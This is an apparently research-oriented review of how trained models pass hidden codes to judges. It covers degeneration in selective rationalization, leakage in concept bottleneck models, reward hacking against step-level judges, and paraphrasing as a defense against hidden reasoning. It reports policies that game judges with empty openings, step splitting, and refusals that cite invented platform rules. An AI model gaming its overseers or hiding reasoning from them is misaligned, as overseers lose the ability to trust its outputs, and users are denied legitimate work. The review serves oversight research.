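A selector and a reader trained together can use meaningless features of the selected text as a code for the answer, a failure called degeneration. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the selector could pick a single comma from every negative review and a single period from every positive one. The reader would then be right whenever the selector was, although neither mark explains anything. Position could also serve as the code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of selecting the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other.

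Nearly every review contains both commas and periods, so the information about the label comes from which mark the selector chooses to show. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and the selector shows a period for 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and a comma for the rest. A reader who sees a period can then be 90% sure that the review is positive, and the punctuation mark carries 0.53 bits of information about the label.

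Such a code can start by accident. Early in training, the selector picks words more or less at random, and some meaningless mark may turn up a little more often in positive reviews. The reader learns to rely on it, which makes selecting it pay, so the selector picks it more often. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, explain why the pair then gets stuck. In their example, a document has two sentences, the first more informative than the second, and the table shows the loss that both networks suffer:

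| | Reader used to sentence 1 | Reader used to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If training starts in the bottom right corner, neither network can lower the loss by changing alone. The selector would raise the loss from 2 to 10 by switching to the better sentence, because the reader has never learned to use it. The reader would raise it from 2 to 20 by preparing for a sentence that the selector never shows. The selector can keep choosing a comma for the same reason.

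Yu and colleagues (2019) tested a selector on passages from real reviews describing a beer's appearance, penalizing it for keeping more than three fragments or more than 20% of the words. The selector tended to keep color words. From a review praising a dark beer with "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these passages begin with the color, so the selector could use some colors to mean "positive" and others to mean "negative". The reader was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full passages.

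This is suggestive, but the researchers inferred the code from the kind of words selected, and a beer's color may also indicate its quality. The labels were also unbalanced, so it is hard to tell how much better 76.4% is than guessing.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. Here the labels were balanced, and the selector kept eight words on average. In one version, a classifier read the full text first and told the selector which label it predicted. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict the label from the leftover words:

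| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Told the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Told the predicted label, with a third player | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A classifier with the full text scored 87.1%. The reader was almost as accurate with just eight words chosen by the selector that knew the predicted label. Yet the words left over were more informative than those left over after a random selection, so the chosen words were apparently worse evidence than random ones. The reader was very likely getting the answer from a code in the selector's word choices. An arguer resembles this selector because it knows its conclusion before it writes.

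### Attempts to stop the code

The third player in the table is the remedy that Yu and colleagues (2019) propose. It reads the leftover words and tries to predict the label, and the selector has to make it fail. If L_r is the reader's loss and L_t the third player's, the selector pays a penalty of

max(L_r − L_t + h, 0),

which disappears only when the third player does worse than the reader by at least h. A selector that spends its few words on a code leaves the real evidence behind, where the third player finds it. Adding this penalty cut the accuracy from leftover words from 85.8% to 73.6% and cost the reader 1.7 points. On a set of reviews in which people had marked the relevant words, the share of selected words that were relevant rose from 68% to 86%.

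The penalty works because a code takes up space that the evidence needs. A selector with enough room could keep all the evidence and still add a comma as a code. An arguer always has enough room, because it can hint at the conclusion in the wording of a claim without dropping the claim. A check on what the argument omits would therefore miss most wording leakage.

Chang and colleagues use competition instead. One selector gets positive reviews and a rival gets negative ones. Both pick words that make their reviews look positive, and a reader tries to tell the two selections apart. A second group does the same for "negative". The first selector gains nothing by picking a comma, because the rival can pick one too. It does better with words that are rare in negative reviews, which the rival often can't find. Similarly, if arguers on both sides all start writing "gave", an alert judge can no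 longer learn anything from the word.

Their proof assumes that words occur independently. The results on beer reviews are mixed. F1, the usual measure, combines precision and recall against the words people marked as relevant, with 100 as a perfect score. Compared with the original method, competition raised F1 from 56.2 to 59.9 for appearance and from 47.5 to 50.9 for taste and mouthfeel, but lowered it from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma. The researchers didn't plant a code or look for one, so these scores are only indirect evidence that competition prevents codes.

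In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) did plant such a code. Their remedy gives the selector and the reader a shared encoder, the part of a network that turns words into numerical representations. The encoder has to process the full text for the selector, so it keeps learning which words matter, and the reader benefits. They prove that if training succeeds perfectly, the reader gives the same output for any two meaningless selections, so the selector cannot use them as a code.

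To test this, they trained the selector in advance to use the first word of a review as a signal, keeping it for one label and dropping it for the other. They stopped once the signal was right more often than a chosen threshold, then trained the selector together with a new reader:

| Threshold for planted signal | Separate encoders: F1 | Separate encoders: accuracy | Shared encoder: F1 | Shared encoder: accuracy |
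|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43.9 | 87.2% | 59.6 | 84.0% |
| 65% | 42.7 | 83.9% | 63.4 | 81.5% |
| 70% | 10.8 | 84.1% | 58.1 | 88.3% |
| 75% | 8.8 | 87.6% | 51.0 | 84.8% |

Without a planted signal, the two methods scored about the same, 65.5 and 67.0. With the strongest signal, the networks with separate encoders selected almost none of the words that people had marked, but their accuracy did not drop, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

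The experiment shows that joint training can preserve a code, but not how often one arises on its own. The researchers introduced the code themselves, just as Lyu and colleagues planted single-bracket answers in a model's training data. The remedy is also poorly suited to oversight, because a judge that shares most of its network with the arguer isn't an independent check.

In another test, Liu and colleagues started the reader off with a bias instead. In the hardest setting, the original method had an F1 of 0.6, compared with 52.9 with a shared encoder. The remedy from the 2021 paper on interlocking also had an F1 of 0.6. It adds a second reader that sees the whole document but gives some parts more weight than others.

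In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) interfere with any code the selector uses to pass the answer to the reader. During training, they replace some of the selected words with random ones, mostly words that are common in all documents and so reveal little about any particular one. If the selector signals the answer by choosing commas, these replacements often remove the signal.

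They tested this on film reviews, because the website that had supplied the beer reviews had asked researchers to withdraw them. They built the selector on the language model BERT and either froze BERT's weights or trained them. Without noise, the trainable selector had a lower F1 than the frozen one (27.6 compared with 30.0). Noise raised the trainable selector's F1 to 33.3 and the frozen one's to 30.5. This fits the view that a more capable selector is more likely to develop a code, although the trainable selector's scores without noise varied a lot between runs.

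Adding noise raised F1 on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against evidence, from 36.7 to 39.5, but lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 78.2%. It also sometimes trained the selector to leave out common words that belonged in the explanation, such as "film". The method leaves distinctive words alone because they usually carry the meaning, so a code that used them would mostly still work.

### Correlations that selection creates

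A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label without being a reason for it. These correlations usually come from the data, as when "nobody" predicts contradiction in SNLI. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that cooperative selection can create them even in clean data. If T is a meaningless pattern, Y is the label and g is the selector, then P(Y | T) = P(Y) in the full reviews, but P(Y | T, g) can differ from P(Y) in the selected text. Balancing the dataset, as Niven and Kao did, can't prevent this, because the selection creates the correlation.

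In one experiment, a selector kept about 10% of the words in reviews of a beer's aroma. It was not rewarded for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A reader trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A reader trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real information about the reviewer's opinion.

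However, the first reader did much worse on reviews it hadn't seen, so the 95% was mostly memorization. A random selection can't signal the label of a new review. The experiment shows how easily a reader learns to rely on meaningless fragments. This is only the first half of the loop that produces a code.

In their second experiment, the researchers trained an attacker to pick words from a review that would make the reader predict the wrong label. For example, if the reader has learned that a period means "positive", the attacker can pick a period from a negative review. The attacker succeeded very often against ordinary cooperative pairs. The researchers then trained the reader to give each label a 50% probability whenever it saw the attacker's selections. After this training, the attacks succeeded only about half the time, and F1 rose in all nine settings on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0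 points.

A successful attack doesn't prove that there is a code, because many reviews contain both praise and criticism, and the attacker may just find the criticism. The gains in F1 make the researchers' interpretation more convincing, though each text result comes from a single random seed. An overseer could similarly train an attacker to reword steps without changing their meaning, then train the judge to give the original and reworded steps the same score.

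### Concept bottleneck models

Numbers can carry a hidden answer as easily as words can. This can happen in concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first estimate named concepts and then predict the label from those estimates alone. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that looks for dots and streaks in a picture of a skin lesion and uses them to predict melanoma. A doctor can check the picture for streaks and correct the model if it reported them wrongly. The paper points out that some software built on language models has the same design, in which the model answers a fixed list of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

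The label leaks through the exact scores. Suppose the label is positive when either of two concepts is present. The score for the first concept could be 0.1 when both are absent and 0.4 when only the second is present. Both scores count as a correct "no", but the second stage can infer the label from the difference. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task of this kind. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept.

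Makonnen and colleagues' measure, I(y; ĉ | c), captures this kind of leakage. Parisini and colleagues use a related one, which compares how much the score and the true concept each reveal about the label. For one concept with true value c, predicted score ĉ and label y, it is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

If the true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty about the label and the score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.2.

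One way to test whether a model depends on the leaked information is to replace all its scores with the true concept values, which shouldn't hurt a model that uses the scores only as concepts. Two models trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the label. The replacement did not hurt the first model. The second, whose training put less weight on getting the concepts right, ended up 67.4 percentage points below what a second stage trained on the true values could achieve. The equivalent test for arguments is to score neutral rewrites of the steps.

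Putting more weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never eliminated it in models that used scores. Models that passed on only yes-or-no values had leakage close to zero on every dataset.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how much of a model's accuracy can depend on leaked information. One task was to identify the shape of an object from other properties of the picture. They left the object's horizontal position off the list of concepts and measured how much of the uncertainty about it the model's internal representation removed, beyond what the listed concepts explain. They also tested their own remedy, a penalty for representing anything except the listed concepts:

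| Model | Information about horizontal position | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Yes-or-no values | 28.2% | 24.2% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The listed concepts carried little information about the shape, so the ordinary model's 99.9% came mainly from information that wasn't supposed to pass through. Converting the values to yes-or-no kept that information from reaching the second stage, although the representation still held it.

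The weak penalty removed more than half of the measured leakage but lowered accuracy by only 7 points. Horizontal position is just one part of what can leak, so measured leakage and accuracy needn't fall together. Still, a large drop in measured leakage does not necessarily mean a large drop in its effect. The penalty was less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even the strong version reduced measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

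Models leaked some useless information even without a reward for doing so. In the same task, the ordinary bottleneck removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position, which has no bearing on the shape.

### What yes-or-no values can and can't do

Converting a score to yes or no removes the extra information in the exact number, but a single yes or no can still indicate "for" or "against". If training rewarded a concept predictor for signaling the label, it could output "yes" for streaks whenever it predicted melanoma, whether or not streaks were present.

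Parisini and colleagues trained the concept stage of their yes-or-no models only on true concepts and trained the second stage separately, so nothing rewarded the first stage for helping the second. The near-zero leakage in these models therefore reflects separate training as well as yes-or-no values. If the two stages were trained together, a false "yes" would still lower concept accuracy, which an overseer who knows the true concepts can measure. In an argument, the equivalent would be a false claim, which a judge has some chance of catching, whereas choosing "gave" over "took" involves no error to catch.

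Modular judging under the weakest-link rule is a kind of concept bottleneck. The judges' scores take the place of the concept predictions, and the rule turns them into a verdict. Because the rule is fixed, it can't learn to extract hidden information from a score such as 0.83. Restricting judges to "pass" or "fail" would therefore do little to prevent conclusion leakage, which happens earlier, when the arguer's wording reveals the conclusion to the judge. Preventing it would require limits on that wording, such as a standard form for each step.

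### A defense of some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as harmful. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. Without the concept "scales", for instance, a model may be unable to recognize reptiles from the other concepts alone. Some leakage then makes the model more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign if people can still improve the predictions by correcting the concepts, and reports that models can gain accuracy from leakage and still benefit from corrections if training also rewards correct labels after the true concepts have replaced the predicted ones.

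The usual objection to leakage is that it hides part of the model's reasoning. The paper argues that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. That is fair, but without leakage the model's failures are at least visible, since it gets reptiles wrong.

How convincing the defense is depends on the bottleneck's purpose. A doctor who wants the best prediction may welcome the extra information. A modular judge is meant to check the steps without relying on the arguer's opinion, so a hint defeats the purpose even when it makes the verdict more accurate. A closer parallel is an argument that leaves out a premise it needs. The arguer's confidence might leak through the wording and lead the judge to pass the step, but an overseer should want that step to fail so that the arguer has to state the premise.

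### Readers that learn and judges that don't

A code works only if the reader can interpret it. In all the examples of degeneration, the reader was trained alongside the selector, and training rewarded both when the reader predicted the right label. A frozen judge has never learned that a comma means "negative" and is not rewarded for learning it. It would probably give the same score whichever punctuation mark the arguer used, so training wouldn't reinforce either one.

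Some evidence suggests that the reader's learning matters. Liu and colleagues (2022) varied how fast the selector and the reader learned under the original method. The selected words agreed best with people's choices when the reader learned about a fifth as fast as the selector. The reader always learned at least a little, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a frozen one.

Chang and colleagues also tested a frozen reader. They trained a classifier on full reviews, froze it, and then trained selectors to find the words that most raised its score for a given label. On beer reviews, F1 was lower than with a reader trained alongside the selectors (for example, 29.4 instead of 47.5 for taste and feel in the mouth). On Amazon reviews of books and electronics, it was higher (39.8 instead of 29.5 for books). Freezing the reader prevents it from developing a new code with the selectors,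 but it doesn't ensure that the selected words are good reasons, because training can still lead a selector to pick words the classifier overreacts to.

Human readers also never trained with the selector, and real words taken out of context can mislead them. Chang and colleagues showed crowd workers words that a selector had picked to suggest the opposite of a review's true sentiment, and warned them that some selections were meant to trick them. For hotel cleanliness, the workers still guessed the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, though often from words about other aspects of the hotel. This kind of content leakage, which doesn't depend on a code, is also a problem for a conclusion-blind judge who sees a single well-chosen step.

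If the judge is frozen, the likely danger is that ordinary words it already responds to, such as "gave" and "took", will reveal the conclusion. Arbitrary codes become a danger when the judge keeps learning, especially if the judge and arguer are both rewarded for correct verdicts, as the reader and selector are. This is another reason to reward judges instead for recognizing sound steps, using examples the arguer didn't write.

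Other differences could make the problem better or worse. An arguer has far more ways to signal than a selector, because it writes its own words instead of choosing from those already in the document. But the reader only has to guess the label, while a modular judge has to say whether a claim follows from the items below it. A judge who did this without bias would gain nothing from a code, even one they could read. The selectors and readers are also small networks by 2026 standards, and most of them only sort reviews into positive and negative.

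An overseer who retrains judges can check for a private code by adapting Anwar and colleagues' comparison so that the old judge and a new one, who has never trained with the arguer, both try to guess the conclusion from the steps. If only the old judge can guess it, that judge has probably developed a code with the arguer, and replacing the judge would make the code useless. Replacement wouldn't help if the new judge can guess the conclusion too.

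## Evidence from policies trained against step-by-step judges

A fixed judge can't develop a private code with an arguer, but the arguer can still learn to write whatever the judge already overrates. Researchers have seen this repeatedly when training language models to solve math problems, using scores from a judge that grades each step as the reward. These experiments are closer to the original question than the ones with selectors and readers, because only the writer learns.

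The runs test whether ordinary training finds wording that raises a step's score without making the step sounder. If it didn't, there would be little reason to expect training to make the wording reveal more of the conclusion. But none of the runs hid a conclusion from the judge, and nobody tested whether a reader could guess one from a single step, so the central part of the question remains untested here.

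### How step scores train a model

The policy, which is the model being trained, writes a solution in steps, and a trained step-level reward model scores each one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the score as the predicted probability that a step is valid, given the problem and all the earlier steps. Such a judge therefore has more context than a modular judge.

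For each problem, the policy usually writes several solutions. Training then makes the words in high-scoring steps more likely and those in low-scoring steps less likely. The score doesn't indicate why a step did well, so any feature that tends to come with high scores becomes more common, whether or not the judge's designers meant to reward it. The main limit, which Lyu and colleagues found, is that the policy must already produce the feature occasionally. When a policy raises its score without getting better at the task, researchers call it reward hacking.

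The way training combines the step scores also matters. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum of those scores instead, which turns the weakest-link rule into a training reward. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the first step gets 1.8 under the sum and 0.1 under the minimum.

With the sum of the step scores, a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem and never solve it, because the judge scored such remarks higher than the policy's calculations. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With the minimum step score, average accuracy rose to 49.3%, about the same as with rewards for correct final answers (48.3%).

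The minimum only delayed the hacking. In every run that relied on the judge alone, the policy eventually exploited the judge, in one case at training step 270. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The judge gave these empty openings high scores because it reads from left to right and scores each step without seeing whether anything follows. This judge had done well on standard tests of finding errors in solutions.

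A modular judge would have the same blind spot, since it never sees the other steps. Someone else has to check that the steps together form an argument for the root claim. Cheng and colleagues kept training stable by also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, which raised average accuracy to 53.3%. An overseer could do something similar by including questions with known answers.

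### Style on fixed text and style after training

The most relevant study is by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, who put open step-level reward models through three tests. In the first, they edited existing solutions and recorded how much the score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the edits kept the meaning, and the rest should have lowered the score. These are the average changes for two judges of 7 billion parameters each:

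| Edit | Qwen judge | Skywork judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing and changes in length nearly always moved the score by less than 0.1, so the judges may ignore style. They were less reliable at noticing errors. It is unclear which judge was better at spotting a mismatched question, because Tiwari and colleagues say that Skywork was, but Skywork appears to have done worse on average.

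In the second test, the researchers searched for strings of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the average score of eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92 with a smaller Skywork judge, which has 1.5 billion parameters. These strings were mostly formatting and connecting words like "Therefore". Scores rose by at most 0.07 with the larger Skywork judge and 0.02 with the Qwen judge.

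In the third test, they trained a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, with the judge's score as the only reward. Against the small Skywork judge, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. Against the Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had come to answer with only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen judge looks for the first wrong step, and this sentence contains no errors. The study's headline result, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines the two runs.

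The important result is that the reward rose so far even though accuracy was low. The low accuracy alone is not very surprising, because a policy this small can hardly solve AIME problems.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues took the policy trained against the small Skywork judge and had it solve problems from the following year's contest. They then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again:

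| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

The share of the gain that disappeared with rephrasing is

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%.

This is the same method as using a neutral editor to separate wording leakage from content leakage, applied to scores instead of guesses. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because the rephrasing may have left some of the favored style in place or made the solutions less clear. The comparison also lacks rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, which would show how much rephrasing alone lowers scores.

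The other 57% came from what the solutions claimed, or from style that remained after the rephrasing. It isn't evidence of better reasoning either, because accuracy on the training problems hardly improved. An arguer could likewise gain by choosing claims that the judge overrates, and rewording them would not remove that gain.

The 43% also does not measure conclusion leakage. A judge of mathematics has no obvious reason to prefer one numerical answer to another, so the policy probably learned to sound competent rather than to hint at a conclusion the judge liked.

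### Why the test on fixed text was misleading

Part of the difference comes from the choice of judges. Tiwari and colleagues ran the style edits on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork judge but trained the policy against the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which the second test had shown to be much easier to fool. The Qwen judge is a fairer comparison because the same one was used in all three tests. Style edits hardly changed its scores and it resisted the added strings, but a policy trained against it got a perfect score with an empty sentence. That failure had little to do with style, and no test on fixed text had predicted it.

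There is also a general reason to expect such surprises. A test on fixed text measures the effect of a typical rewording, while training selects for the rewordings that raise the score most. Suppose rewordings don't change the score on average, but their individual effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the figure for rephrasing with the larger Skywork judge. About 95% of rewordings would then change the score by less than 0.1, but the best of 16 would raise it by 0.09 on average, and the best of 1,000 by 0.16. Training can raise the score further, because it makes successful wording more common and then samples new variations on it.

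Training against a judge can also make the policy's writing very different from anything the judge has seen. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading if the policy writes differently from the models that produced the benchmark's text. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual tests for step-level judges, which measure how well the judges find errors and rank solutions but not how they behave when a writer optimizes against them.

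The small tone effects in the earlier experiments on judges are therefore weak evidence of what a trained arguer could achieve. If neutral rewording barely changes a judge's scores before training, an overseer should still repeat the measurement on text from the trained arguer.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

An arguer usually chooses how to divide its argument as well as how to word it. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, show how quickly a policy can learn to exploit this choice. Their judge wrote a short assessment of each step, marked it correct or incorrect, and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. They tried four ways of turning these marks into a reward:

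| Reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Added a second, easier problem, until format rules prevented it |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Split its work into more steps |
| Verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agreed with it | Split its work into more steps |
| 80% verdict, 20% step marks divided by the number of steps | Put everything into one step |

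The verdict-only policy would get a problem wrong and then solve an unrelated one, such as multiplying a matrix by a number. The judge gave full marks for the extra problem. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it stopped this.

Splitting solutions into more steps raised the reward because easy steps dilute a mistake. In one example, the policy solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with the same correct answer. If one step in each solution had been wrong, the share of correct steps would have been 94.7% with 19 steps and 97.4% with 39. This share had a weight of 40% in the reward, so the longer solution would have gained only 0.011. Training still steadily increased the number of steps.

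When the formula divided each mark by the number of steps, it favored solutions with fewer steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution scored 0.1, while a solution written as one correct step scored 1. The policy learned to put its whole solution between one pair of step markers.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a policy that collapsed to a single very long step, because the way they averaged rewards accidentally penalized solutions with more steps. But such changes don't always come from the step scores. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used headings to divide solutions into steps. Before training, 98.3% of solutions had at least one heading, and afterward many had one or none. They attribute this mainly to a rule that gave zero reward to overlong solutions. When they trained a related model without the rule, the number of steps stayed much more varied.

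The weakest-link rule gives an arguer a reason to merge steps, because a good argument with more steps is more likely to fail. Merging also weakens the protection against hints, because each judge reads more of the argument and can combine the hints in it. A policy that learned to merge steps just to pass more often would therefore leak more of its conclusion, even if it never learned to hint.

The simplest remedy is to let someone else divide the argument into steps, or to limit how much a step may contain. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes another, in which neighboring steps with the same mark count as one in the reward. Repeating an approved pattern then earns nothing extra, which would discourage splitting steps but not merging them.

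Rahman and colleagues' results also show that training against a step-by-step judge can work. With the format rules in place, the verdict-only reward raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on correct final answers. The risk of hacking depends on the judge, the formula and the length of training, and a policy can make real improvements before hacking starts.

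### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using judges that scored whole responses to general requests, such as writing an essay. They trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores of a large reference model, gpt-oss-120b, trained policies against the smaller judges, and then had the large model score the policies' responses.

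On fixed responses, all the trained judges below agreed closely with the large model. A value of 100 would mean perfect agreement:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with large model | Policies' final scores from large model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given grading criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from large model | 89.3 | High |
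| 4B, reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from large model | 85.9 | High |

Judges' agreement on fixed responses poorly predicted the results of training against them. Training against the judge with the highest agreement produced policies that the large model scored badly. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than one point but had opposite results in training. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it.

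The high scores came from another form of hacking. Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from one of the successful policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found the same trick throughout. The model refused the request and claimed that a platform policy prohibited it. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, a favorable assessment of its own refusal, and an invented rule against exactly what the user had asked for. For example, when a user asked for an essay on personal habits, the rule prohibited such essays.

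This fooled the large model even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

A modular judge might be less exposed to this trick, since it sees one step and not a whole response with a review attached. But a step can also include a claim that the step is sound. The result matters more because it implies that replacing the judge wouldn't help against wording that most judges overrate. Most judges probably overrate hints like "gave" and "took".

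The large model's scores for the policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, apparently once the policies had learned the trick. An experiment on conclusion leakage that stopped after a few hundred steps could easily miss a habit that appears later.

Better judges do help in some settings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model checked responses against separate criteria, which is closer to modular judging than a single overall score. A policy trained with a weak checker peaked at step 200 and then got worse, while one trained with a strong checker improved until the end of the run. With the weak checker, the rate of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policy sizes tested.

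Another option is to restrain the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a policy trained against a small judge learned to fill its solutions with brackets and web-page tags. A penalty for moving away from the original model reduced this, and so did a method that steers training away from weights where small changes have large effects. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty didn't prevent hacking in their runs. It would probably do little against wording leakage, because an arguer that switches from "took" to "gave" still writes much as it did before.

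### Which beliefs pass from judge to policy

In most of these runs, the policy exploited a judge's weakness for a certain form of text. An arguer that hints at its conclusion instead exploits the judge's opinion of the subject. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) offers some evidence that training can pass on such opinions. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained models to answer factual questions from memory or decline to answer.

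One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy trained against it then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that type. The problem was not visible in the policy's overall accuracy or refusal rate. By contrast, when a judge wrongly rewarded an individual answer, the policy memorized that answer for that question only.

If arguments work the same way, a judge's general dislike of street closures would affect an arguer far more than a mistaken belief about one street. An overseer would have to look at results for each kind of conclusion separately, since averages could hide the effect. However, Yue and Vance's judges saw the answers they were scoring, so a policy could score higher by changing its answer and had no need to hint at anything. An arguer free to choose its side could also switch to the one judges prefer.

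Rahman and colleagues report a related problem that arose when they showed the right answer to the model that labeled steps for training their judges. The model tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. This resembles the belief bias in the experiments on judges, and it supports hiding the conclusion.

It was less clear whether showing the labeling model the answer did harm overall. Judges trained on these labels scored 66.4 on a test of finding errors, compared with 67.5 for judges trained on majority votes from 16 attempts without the answer. But judges trained on a single attempt without the answer scored only 63.9. Knowing the answer may have helped the labeling model more than it hurt, and majority votes may have done better only because they used more attempts.

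An arguer assigned to a side that judges dislike can't change its conclusion, so it can gain only through its choice of claims and wording. Hinting at the conclusion this way probably isn't difficult to learn, because a hint only passes on something the arguer already knows. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models learn to pass on a value they already know far more easily than they learn to carry out a computation in hidden form.

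## Paraphrasing as a countermeasure

If the arguer's wording can sway the judge, an overseer can try to hide that wording by having a separate model paraphrase each step. The model keeps the step's meaning, and the judge scores only the paraphrase. For example, if the arguer wrote that the trial "gave" 900 metres of street to people on foot, the judge might read that the trial closed 900 metres of street to cars.

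The paraphraser has to preserve the meaning, or the judge will score a claim that the arguer never made. It also must not be given the conclusion, because it could then use vocabulary typical of that side of the argument. An overseer should therefore send it one step at a time, each in a fresh context. This can't work for the last step, which states the conclusion.

The paraphraser also shouldn't share the arguer's habits of word choice. A copy of the arguer would probably choose "gave" for the same reasons. A model from a different company should be better, but the experiments on inference datasets suggested that different language models leave similar cues in their writing.

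It is hard to find a suitable model to do the paraphrasing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a weak paraphraser might miss important things, while a strong one, such as a copy of the model it is checking, might collude with that model. It also notes that rewording can lower a reasoning model's performance by removing hedge words. Hedges matter in an argument too, because they are part of the claim. "The closure may have slowed ambulances" needs less evidence than "the closure slowed ambulances", so a judge could reject a sound step because the paraphraser dropped the hedge.

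### The limit of three bits per kilobyte

*Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) contains the best-known measurement of what rewording removes. Roger and Greenblatt worried that a model might hide parts of its reasoning in its choice of words and use them later in the same text, so that a reader couldn't tell how the model reached its answer.

To test paraphrasing as a defense, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that used a language model to answer a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser reworded the answer, and another program, given the hiding method, tried to recover the string. GPT-4 also compared the answers with reference answers before and after rewording, to check how much the process lowered their quality. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded them,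 because Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser that was too weak to read a hidden message and carry it over.

The questions came from two datasets. They used 256 from AlpacaEval, a varied set of general instructions, and 254 from AQUA-RAT, a set of math problems. If a string has n bits and the program recovers it intact a fraction f of the time, their estimate of how much information gets through is

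C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

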